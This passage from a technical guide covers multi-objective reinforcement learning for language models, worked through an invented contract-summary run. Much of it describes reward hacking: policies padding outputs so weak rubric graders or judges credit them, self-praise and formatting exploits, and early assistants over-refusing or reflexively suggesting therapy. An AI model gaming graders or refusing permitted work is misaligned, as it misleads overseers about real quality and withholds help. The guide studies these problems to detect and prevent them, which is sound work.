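If accuracy still falls, uneven spreads don't fully explain the divergence. But the fall doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the coverage grader. In Liu and colleagues' maths experiment, correctness dipped under both methods even though the length grader couldn't be fooled. A persistent fall doesn't establish a trade-off either, because the policy can still learn an easy component at the expense of a hard one after normalisation, and correctness in that experiment later recovered. Extending the rerun is therefore worthwhile if accuracy has begun to level off by step 300. If it hasn't, the developer still needs to find out whether another policy could have kept both scores high, and whether the higher coverage score reflects better coverage.

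## Decide whether the objectives really trade off

Suppose accuracy still falls when the developer repeats the invented contract run with a different algorithm. The one-page limit may make that loss unavoidable, or training may have missed a better policy. The developer can't examine every possible policy, but a few comparisons can rule out a trade-off or show that the reward gave the extra coverage too much weight.

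### The Pareto frontier and the exchange rate

A policy is dominated if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no available policy dominates. Moving along the frontier improves one objective only by worsening another, whereas a policy below the frontier could improve on one objective without getting worse on the rest.

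The available policies depend on the base model, the training data, the budget and rules such as the one-page limit. Using a larger model or a two-page limit would change the frontier.

A weighted sum selects a point on the frontier by fixing an exchange rate. Hold format constant, and let $f(c)$ be the highest accuracy that any available policy reaches at coverage $c$. The total $0.5 f(c) + 0.3c$ peaks where

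$$f'(c) = -\frac{0.3}{0.5} = -0.6$$

Ideal training would therefore raise coverage until another 0.01 of it cost 0.006 of accuracy. If the frontier bulges outward, so that $f$ is concave, every point on it is the best one for some choice of weights. If it has a dent, no weights lead to the policies inside the dent. Here are three invented policies, none of which dominates another:

| Policy (invented) | Accuracy | Coverage |
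|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Broad | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With a weight of $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on coverage, the middle policy beats the careful one only if $w$ is below 0.57, and beats the broad one only if $w$ is above 0.80. No weight does both. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the general argument. Policies with equal totals lie on a straight line, and the best policy is where that line last touches the attainable region as it moves outward. A straight line can't touch the bottom of a dent. If the frontier curves inward along its whole length, only the two endpoints can win, as *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out. In such a case, a small change in the weights may send a run from one extreme to the other. (Both papers call the inward-curving shape concave, which is the opposite of the usual meaning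 for a graph of accuracy against coverage.)

A minimum coverage of 0.70 can select the middle policy, which has the highest accuracy of the policies that meet it. Li and colleagues allow weights on some objectives to be combined with minimum scores for others. They note that the problem is concave if the algorithm can choose any probability distribution over responses. For instance, choosing at random between the careful and broad policies averages 0.70 on both objectives, which beats the middle policy. The problem may not be concave in a neural network's parameters. A client who receives a broad, less accurate summary half the time also may not consider the average a compromise.

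### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The conflict between helping users and avoiding harm is probably the best-documented one in language-model training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. As a policy learns to refuse such requests, its harmlessness score rises and its helpfulness score falls. This divergence is legitimate because both graders are scoring accurately.

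Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected separate human preferences for each and trained reward models on different mixtures. A reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of preferences often conflicted. The conflict affected larger models less. Giving the harmlessness data ten times the weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

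The policies diverged too, and many early ones recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the comparison data, while helpfulness probably still had room to improve. Bai and colleagues partly blame their data collection. For harmlessness, they asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses, which taught the model what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. Refusing was an easy way to score well. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem, so some of the lost helpfulness was avoidable.

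Researchers at OpenAI later avoided more of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained two models the same way except for the safety training. The first learned either to comply or to refuse. The second trained on the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, so it could also earn credit for a safe partial answer or a useful alternative. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the second model's responses safe, against 87% for the first. They found the second model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first in 30%.

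On average, then, the second model dominated the refusal-trained one. But on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, an automated grader found slightly more violations from the second model.

The conflict also varies between prompts, which the average doesn't show. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives examples with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user asks for a senator's home address, giving it scores about 10 points higher on helpfulness than refusing, and about 45 points lower on harmlessness. No response can both give the address and withhold it. When a user asks for help building a phishing website, a refusal that offers legitimate guidance scores about 17 points higher on helpfulness than a bare refusal, and only about 6 points lower on harmlessness. In another pair, both responses are refusals with the same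 ending, and the scores disagree only because of the phrasing.

The conflict also persists in small reward models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 of them on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This measure overstates the conflict on the helpfulness tasks, where the mixed models' average accuracy was only about one point below the helpfulness-only models'. Much of the shortfall came from tests with misleading answers, on which the harmlessness-only models did unexpectedly well.

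### The dominance test

If another available policy matches the gain without the loss, the gain did not require the loss. The second policy must match the gain in full, because a policy that gained less may have lost less only because it changed less.

In their maths experiments, for example, Liu and colleagues gave equal rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table compares the AIME results of GRPO with those of GDPO, their method, which normalises each reward separately. The test allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens, so an answer longer than 4,000 tokens could still count as correct.

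| Model | Measure on AIME | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO shortened DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's answers even more than GRPO did but lost only 0.4 points, compared with GRPO's 6.7, so 6.3 points of GRPO's loss were avoidable. With only the GRPO result, the whole loss could have seemed a necessary result of shortening the answers. The 6.3-point difference amounts to about two problems out of 30, which would be weak evidence on its own. GDPO also did better than GRPO on both measures in all four of the other maths tests, which makes the conclusion much safer.

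For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO lost 9.1 points and GDPO lost 6.8. If the difference is not noise, at least 2.3 of the points GRPO lost were avoidable. The other 6.8 may be unavoidable if responses are to be shorter, but two methods failing to prevent the loss doesn't establish that.

The dominance test can show that objectives don't trade off, but it can't prove that they do. That would require showing that every available policy suffers the loss, and training only produces a few of them. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, a developer could easily have concluded too soon that accuracy and brevity trade off. The model's AIME accuracy started at 55.4% and fell to 50.2% under GRPO and 53.1% under GDPO. Liu and colleagues then changed the reward so that a response got the length point only if its answer was correct. With that reward, GDPO reached 57.7%, and the share of answers over the length limit still fell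 from 85.6% to 12.3%. Most of the shortening was therefore possible without losing accuracy. The original reward had brought that share down to 0.2%, however, so removing the last long answers may still lower accuracy.

A set of trained policies can also look like a frontier when it isn't one. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open-weight models on simulated tasks such as updating a patient's medication. An independent judge scored each result from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Across all training configurations, the changes in the two scores lay close to one downward-sloping line ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both objectives at once only produced another point on that line.

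Yet GPT-5.1 dominated three of the four starting models, scoring 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. A fairly simple strategy, using the tools to find a safe approach and then acting, typically earned full marks on both. The tasks themselves therefore don't force the trade-off, though GPT-5.1 is a much stronger model, and one with 8 billion parameters may not be able to do as well. Plaut leaves open whether the training method, the amount of data or a real conflict produced the line.

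In the invented contract run, none of the checkpoints at steps 100, 200 and 300 dominates another, so the run alone doesn't show whether the objectives trade off. If the rerun matches step 300's coverage and format scores with an accuracy of 0.63, then 0.05 of the original 0.07 loss in accuracy was avoidable, and the cause of the other 0.02 is still unknown. If several different methods all lost about 0.02, a trade-off would become more plausible. The developer could also test the suspected cause, the page limit, by allowing two pages. If the loss disappears, the limit was probably responsible.

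### The exchange-rate test

Even an unavoidable loss may be a bad bargain. Between steps 200 and 300 of the invented run, the policy gave up 0.07 of accuracy for 0.17 of coverage, a rate of

$$\frac{0.07}{0.17} \approx 0.41$$

The total rises whenever the accuracy lost per unit of coverage gained is below $0.3/0.5 = 0.60$, so it rose here. If the system's owner, who is responsible for the summaries, would accept a rate of at most 0.20, then a coverage gain of 0.17 justifies losing at most 0.034 of accuracy. The run lost about twice that. The weights are wrong for this owner even if the coverage gain is real and no better policy exists. With the accuracy weight still at 0.5, a coverage weight of 0.1 would match the owner's rate, and the total would have fallen by 0.016 over the same interval.

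Most people can't name such a rate, but they can judge examples. If each summary simply passes or fails on each quality, the run gained about 2.4 passes on coverage for every pass it lost on accuracy. The weights require only 1.7, and this owner wants at least 5. Showing the owner some of the summaries on both sides of the exchange helps, because a false statement about a termination date matters more than one about a letterhead. The owner may also refuse any exchange below some level of accuracy. A single rate can't express that, so the reward would also need a minimum accuracy score.

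An average rate can also hide an acceptable trade-off followed by an unacceptable one. If a checkpoint at step 250 had accuracy of 0.64 and coverage of 0.81, the loss in one score per unit gained in the other would be $0.01/0.06 \approx 0.17$ in the first half of the interval and $0.06/0.11 \approx 0.55$ in the second. Both exchanges raise the composite reward under the original weights, but the owner would accept only the first, so stopping at step 250 might be enough.

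The rate of 0.60 applies to a plain weighted sum. When the algorithm normalises each component separately, the rate also depends on the components' spreads. With the same weights and the earlier example's spreads of 0.30 for coverage and 0.10 for accuracy, training rewards a trade only if its rate is below $(0.3/0.30)/(0.5/0.10) = 0.20$.

### Tracing the frontier with a few weights

To see which bargains are possible, the developer can train several policies with different weights and plot their scores. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) used five weights between 0.2 and 0.8 to compare helpfulness with harmlessness. Only the ratio between the two diverging components has to vary, so for the contract run the format weight can stay at 0.2. Here is an invented sweep in which every policy scores 0.99 on format:

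| Accuracy and coverage weights in training (invented) | Accuracy | Coverage | Total under the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.762 |
| 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.788 |
| 0.50 and 0.30 (original run) | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.764 |

No policy in the table dominates another. But the policy trained with weights of 0.60 and 0.20 has a higher total under the original weights than the original policy does. The original run therefore failed to maximise its reward, so the weights alone can't explain its loss of accuracy. Rescoring every policy under every set of weights takes only arithmetic, so it is worth doing after any sweep.

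Evenly spaced weights rarely produce policies that are evenly spaced along the frontier. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions changed the share of over-length answers on AIME by 1.3 points at most, and only the last clearly raised it. *SURF* (2026) proposes a way to choose weights that space the policies evenly. It also describes an older method, Optimistic Linear Support, which repeatedly trains a policy and uses the results to choose the next weights. With a small budget, a developer can do something similar by hand by training with two quite different weight settings, then trying one between them if the results are far apart.

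The main drawback is that every point needs its own training run. *One Model for All* (2026) considers algorithms that trace the whole frontier too compute-intensive for models with billions of parameters. A handful of points is more realistic. Plaut needed about 20 GPU-hours per configuration to train models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights. At that rate, five settings with three seeds each would take 300 GPU-hours, or 12.5 days on one GPU. Reinforcement learning may well need more, because it generates new responses throughout training, whereas Plaut's models trained on a fixed set. Starting every run from the step-200 checkpoint would save time, but it could miss policies that training can only reach from an earlier point.

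A sweep also can't find policies that the training method never reaches, so its points are a lower bound on the frontier. A dip between two points may be real or may result from a failed run.

### When the rising score is false

All of these tests assume that the coverage score measures coverage. If the grader gives credit for merely naming a clause, the sweep plots accuracy against clause-naming and doesn't show how much accuracy falls as real coverage improves. Suppose only 0.05 of the 0.17 gain is real. The policy then lost $0.07/0.05 = 1.4$ units of accuracy for each unit of real coverage, so with coverage scored correctly, the change would lower the composite reward even under the original weights.

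The dominance test can fail in the same way. A careful policy might cover the contracts just as well as the policy at step 300 but score only 0.80 because it doesn't pad its summaries with clause names. From that lower score, the developer might wrongly conclude that the coverage gain required the accuracy loss.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that when an agent's safety is scored by how often it refuses, the trade-off between safety and usefulness is an artifact of the measurement. Refusing more raises the safety score but leaves more tasks undone. An agent that completes a task using only the permissions it needs is both safe and useful, but it gets the same refusal score as one that completes the task with far more access than it should have.

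The developer should therefore keep the outputs from every policy in the sweep. If an independent judge later finds that the coverage grader was wrong, the developer can rescore those outputs and correct the points on the plot without any new training. But those policies were trained on the faulty score, so the plot may still be missing better ones.

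## Test the rising component with an independent judge

In the invented contract run, every coverage score so far has come from the suspect grader. The most direct test is to have an independent judge score the saved summaries from steps 200 and 300 for coverage. If the judge's scores also rise by about 0.17, the grader was probably right and the divergence has another cause. If they rise little or not at all, the policy has probably learned to exploit the grader.

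The judge has to score the same outputs on the same criterion. A new batch of summaries would add sampling noise, and a score for overall quality would mix coverage with accuracy. When the outputs and the criterion stay fixed, any difference between the scores comes from the evaluators. The test therefore can't detect a fault in the criterion, or outputs that fool the independent judge too.

### Training against a weak grader and a strong one

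In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran this test throughout training. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. A grader decided which criteria the response met, and the reward was their share of the total weight. The coverage grader in the invented run could work the same way, with one criterion per important clause.

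The independent judge was a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the researchers compared several candidate graders with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains. The researchers then trained a policy against each grader in each domain, using GRPO and otherwise identical settings.

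Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the training reward and the panel's scores rose together.

The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 did the grading.

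| Training step | HealthBench score, weak grader | HealthBench score, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

After step 200, the policy trained against the weak grader lost about 19% of what it had gained, calculated from the paper's scores, although the paper reports 25%. This drop is only 0.015 in a single run, so the final gap of 0.039 between the two policies is better evidence that the grader mattered. The weak grader's score was still rising near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop at step 200.

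### The exploitation rate

To measure how much of the policy's apparent progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training grader credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. For each criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $N_{ik} = 1$ if the credit is new and 0 otherwise. Let $J_{ik} = 1$ if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. With $w_{ik}$ as the criterion's weight,

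$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}$$

The rate is 0 if every new credit is accepted by at least one panel member, and 1 if the whole panel rejects every one. The researchers calculated it every 25 steps on 300 test prompts per domain.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
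| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under GPT-4o-mini again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave these policies higher scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because one panel member's acceptance is enough to clear a credit. The rates are lower bounds only if the three members are rarely all wrong about the same credit. The researchers checked the panel against medical and science experts using macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over passes and fails so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so the panel was not clearly better than the strong grader at matching experts. Some of the GPT-OSS-120B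 credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored only 76.3 and 74.5, so the contrast between the two graders is more reliable than the exact rates.

Grader noise can also produce a high exploitation rate. For example, suppose a policy has stopped changing, and its responses meet 500 criteria and fail another 500. If the grader gets a random 20% of each group wrong at every checkpoint, it will newly credit about 80 criteria from each group. The exploitation rate is then 50%, even though the policy has not changed. As real improvement slows, a larger share of the new credits comes from this noise, so the rate can rise without any new exploitation.

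Noise can't fully explain the results under GPT-4o-mini, because it removes about as many credits as it adds, and the training reward kept rising. But a developer who calculates the rate needs a baseline. They can get one by having a single checkpoint answer the same prompts twice and calculating the rate between the two sets of responses.

### How the graders failed

Across the four main runs, the panel rejected 53,447 new credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the grader failed in each case, then grouped the descriptions into three types. The contract examples here are invented.

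| Type of failure | Share of cases | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the notice period and the penalty for missing it. The summary gives only the notice period. |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks who pays for repairs. The summary says only that the tenant must look after the building. |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the limit on liability. The summary says only that the contract has a liability clause. |

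GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three error types were nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric grading in general rather than from one model's weaknesses. A smaller model sorted the errors into the three types, so the exact proportions are less certain than the finding that all three are common.

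### The new coverage credits in the invented run

Suppose the developer takes 100 of the held-out contracts and lists ten important clauses for each, giving 1,000 equally weighted coverage items. The coverage grader credits 750 items at step 200 and 920 at step 300, in line with its scores on the full set. A panel of three models then checks the same summaries. For simplicity, assume the panel is always unanimous and never credits an item the grader rejected.

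| Coverage grader (invented run) | Panel | Items |
|---|---|---|
| New credit at step 300 | Confirms at step 300 | 80 |
| New credit at step 300 | Rejects at step 300 | 150 |
| Credit at both steps | Confirms at both steps | 580 |
| Credit at both steps | Confirms at step 200, rejects at step 300 | 60 |
| Credit at both steps | Rejects at both steps | 50 |
| Credit at step 200 only | Confirms at step 200 | 60 |
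| No credit at either step | Rejects at both steps | 20 |

Of the 230 new credits, the panel rejects 150, so the exploitation rate is $150/230 \approx 65\%$. Noise could explain some of the rejected credits. The grader withdrew 60 credits over the same interval, so noise may also have added about 60. Even if the panel rejected all 60, noise would not explain the other 90 false credits.

The panel confirms 700 items at step 200 and 660 at step 300, so real coverage fell from 0.70 to 0.66 while the grader's score rose from 0.75 to 0.92. Recalculating the total with the panel's figures gives

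$$0.5(0.65) + 0.3(0.70) + 0.2(0.98) = 0.731$$

at step 200 and

$$0.5(0.58) + 0.3(0.66) + 0.2(0.99) = 0.686$$

at step 300. The total fell by 0.045 instead of rising by 0.018.

This rules out a trade-off between accuracy and coverage over this interval, because both fell. The only real gain was 0.01 in format. The conclusion assumes that accuracy really fell, but an accuracy grader that unfairly marks down long summaries could produce a false decline, so the panel should score accuracy too.

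The evidence that real coverage fell is weaker than the evidence that it did not rise much. From step 200 to step 300, the panel stopped confirming 120 items and started confirming 80 others. If the items were independent, the paired formula would give a standard error of 0.014, and the fall of 0.04 would be 2.8 standard errors. Items from the same contract probably change together, so the true standard error is probably larger. If it were twice as large, the fall could be due to chance, but a real gain of 0.17 could still be ruled out.

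The exploitation rate also misses items that keep their credit after their explanations get worse. The 60 items in the fourth row had proper explanations at step 200 and hollow ones at step 300, but the grader credited them both times, so they never counted as new. The share of all credits that the panel rejects includes these items, so it is worth calculating too. In the invented run, this share rises from $50/750 \approx 7\%$ to $260/920 \approx 28\%$.

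None of this shows that the exploit caused the loss of accuracy, which could also come from uneven spreads in the training algorithm. If the new false statements are mostly in the hollow passages, the exploit is the more likely cause.

### A check that needs no outside judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

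1. Put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and have it write ten responses to each test prompt.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the same policy gives each response, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all the responses.

If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the two log-probabilities, the gap is

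$$\Delta = \text{mean}\,(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}})$$

The gap is normally negative because the responses were generated with the rubric and are more likely with it than without it. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. For example, if the gap were −0.30 at step 100, −0.22 at step 200 and −0.26 at step 300, that would suggest stopping near step 200.

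In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run.

The method depends on the policy writing good responses when it can see the rubric. The researchers confirmed this for both policies trained against the weak grader. With the medical rubric in the prompt, the panel's score stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint they tested, compared with the 0.38 that the policy reached without the rubric.

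The matching peaks are better evidence than the high correlations, because any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly. Even so, stopping at the right time gained little in the medical runs with the weak grader. Across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below the panel's best score, while the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below it.

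The gap also can't identify which criteria the grader credited by mistake. For the invented run, the developer could put only the coverage criteria in the prompt, although the researchers tested whole rubrics. With that prompt, a stalled gap would mean the policy had stopped learning to cover clauses, which could result from neglect as easily as from exploitation. The calculation requires access to the policy's token probabilities, which a hosted training service may not provide.

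### Deliberately faulty graders

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, so it is hard to test a method for detecting it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL, in which they add a known fault to the reward:

$$R = J + 0.5\,b$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary rubric score from a language model, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the response's own quality, and a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the total kept climbing while $J$ stalled or fell. The researchers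 suspect that the policy in the other two runs used the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common answer, which ranged from step 68 to step 478.

How soon the policy exploits a feature seems to depend on how often the feature accompanies good work. Using data from the first 60 steps, Wang and colleagues divided the odds that a good response has the feature by the odds that a poor one does. Self-praise had odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, so it was more common in poor responses, and the policy took at least 460 steps to exploit it. The policy took 68 to 116 steps to exploit features with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. Training reinforces everything in good responses, so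 a feature that appears in them will spread.

Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern matters for the invented run. A summary has to mention a clause to explain it, so naming clauses probably correlates with good coverage early in training. The exploit could therefore have begun before step 200, while the scores were still mostly improving, so the panel should score the earlier checkpoints too.

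The testbed also shows that an outside benchmark may miss the damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a bonus and 31.7 before training. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares general responses, the self-praising policy scored higher, with 10.5 compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores to the same style.

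#### Detecting exploitation from the logs

Wang and colleagues then built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language-model agent that is given only the steps, prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, not the separate values of $J$ and $b$. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut that the policy may be using, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

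Over the six runs with exploitation, the best version's dates were off by a total of 120 steps, compared with 198 for the best general-purpose coding agent. A simpler monitor, which read a few responses at 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the runs. The detector cost about five cents per run.

The detector explained exploits less reliably than it dated them. A version based on another model was only one step off in dating the start of self-praise on HealthBench, but it described the exploit as a formatting template. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms on healthy runs. An alert is a good reason to read the responses it cites, but it doesn't replace an independent judge.

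A developer can follow the same strategy by hand. In the invented run, the developer would count the clauses that summaries name but don't explain, first at widely spaced checkpoints and then at closer intervals where the count rises. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can reveal an exploit but not when it started. In one of Wang and colleagues' early trials, an agent that compared only those two checkpoints dated an exploit to step 631, although it had begun around step 116.

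### When a held-out test uses the same judge

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit found by accident. The project was meant to train reasoning models to abstain from unanswerable questions, and it compared four models and four reward mixtures across 16 runs. One run trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer matched the reference.

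Around step 400, this policy's measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The jump could have been mistaken for a real improvement because SimpleQA was not in the training data. But GPT-4o was also the judge for SimpleQA, and none of the other 15 runs behaved like this.

Su used a simple text comparison as an independent judge, checking whether the responses contained the reference answer or at least its main words. Su also had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to the responses without changing the answers, then judge them again. A second version used GPT-5 for the reformatting and kept GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives results for 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training.

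| Qwen3-4B policy | Judged correct | Contains the reference answer | Judged correct after GPT-4o's reformatting | Judged correct after GPT-5's reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.3% | 8.0% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Mixed rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 22.0% |

The policy trained only on HotpotQA gave the reference answer no more often than the untrained model, but GPT-4o marked about six times as many of its responses correct. The trained policy's responses were longer, with headings, bold text and sections of invented context. Five repeat gradings of the same responses gave scores between 32% and 34%, so noise in the judge did not cause the increase. Repeat grading tests only a judge's consistency, so it could not detect that this judge was consistently wrong.

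Reformatting raised the other policies' scores by 12 to 17 points, so GPT-4o's bias toward structured text was present in every run. Su writes that the exploiting policy barely gained from reformatting because it had already found the style the judge scored highest. That fits three of the four comparisons, where its score fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o did the reformatting. The post also doesn't report how often the reformatted responses contained the reference answer, so the reformatting models may have corrected some answers. Nor does it explain why the training curve reached about 95% when the final sample scored 31.3%.

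Su then replaced the judge's long prompt with a five-line one, set its temperature to 0 and shortened its output. The behaviour has not recurred in many later runs. Several settings changed at once, so it isn't clear which one helped, or whether any did. Only one run in 16 had shown the problem before the change. If each new run still had that chance of developing it, 16 runs would all be clean 36% of the time, and it would take 47 runs to bring the probability below 5%. The new judge also scores both training and evaluation, so a new exploit could again inflate both scores.

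### Stress-test the grader

Su's reformatting experiment is an example of an evaluator stress test. The developer edits outputs in a way that should have a known effect on the score, then checks whether the score responds correctly. For the coverage grader, useful edits include:

| Edit to a saved summary | What a sound coverage grader would do |
|---|---|
| Replace a clause's explanation with its name | Withdraw credit for that clause |
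| Delete half of a two-part requirement | Withdraw credit for that requirement |
| Add a list of clause names without explanations | Leave the score unchanged |
| Add headings and bullet points | Leave the score unchanged |

Suppose the developer takes 100 items that the panel confirmed at step 200 and replaces each explanation with the clause's name. If the grader still credits 70 of them, it is mostly crediting names. The developer should run the same test on the independent judge, because a judge that makes the same mistakes can't expose them.

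If the grader fails a stress test, that proves a policy could exploit it, but not that this policy did. The reverse edit is more informative about a particular run. The developer can remove the unexplained clause names from the step-300 summaries and rescore the summaries with the coverage grader. If coverage drops from 0.92 to about 0.66, the unexplained names account for the false credits.

Stress tests take little enough compute to run before training, but they cover only the weaknesses that someone thought to test. A person also needs to check the edits by hand, since a language model told to change the layout may change the facts too.

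### Choose and calibrate the judge

The safest judge comes from a different developer than the grader and the policy, because related models may share preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel included one model from OpenAI, which also made both training graders. Their unanimity rule, a protection that a single judge lacks, limits the harm because any shared tendency to give credit too easily could only lower the exploitation rate.

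The judge needs the contract, the criterion and the summary. It should not see the training step or the first grader's verdict, and the summaries should come in random order. The judge stops being independent if the developer repeatedly uses its scores to pick checkpoints or settings, because its mistakes then start to shape the final model.

The number of new credits matters more for sample size than the number of contracts. With 230 independent credits and a rate of 65%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. About 100 credits are enough for a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way, and the invented run produced about 100 per 43 contracts. If checkpoints are closer together, more contracts are needed because fewer new credits appear between checkpoints.

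Since credits from one contract aren't independent, a bootstrap over contracts gives a more accurate interval. The developer draws 100 contracts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the rate. After doing this a thousand times, the developer takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. This interval doesn't account for differences between training runs, a limitation Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge in their own intervals.

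Scoring 100 contracts at two checkpoints with three models takes 600 calls if each call covers all ten items, or 6,000 if each item gets its own. Mahmoud and colleagues found that separate calls changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points, so scoring all ten items in one call is probably good enough.

The judge also needs to be checked against human labels. Mahmoud and colleagues used about 3,200 expert labels in each domain, but the labelled responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The panel may be less accurate on responses from a policy that has learned to exploit a grader. For the invented run, people should therefore label items from the step-300 summaries, including both items the panel confirmed and items it rejected.

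Human labels can be noisy too. Five members of Wang's team independently rated how visible a shortcut was in 120 responses, without knowing the training step or the reward, and any two of them agreed on about 85% of the ratings. If two lawyers agree much less often than that on whether a summary explains a clause, the criterion probably needs clearer wording before anyone can calibrate a judge against it.

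The labels can then correct the exploitation rate. Suppose a lawyer reviews 50 of the 150 rejected new credits and 50 of the 80 confirmed ones, and disagrees with the panel on 5 in each group. The estimated number of false credits is

$$150(0.9) + 80(0.1) = 143$$

out of 230, or 62% instead of 65%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel here. If the lawyer had instead accepted half of the rejected credits and still disagreed with 5 of the 50 confirmed ones, the estimate would drop to 36%.

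## Look for exploitation that leaves the components in agreement

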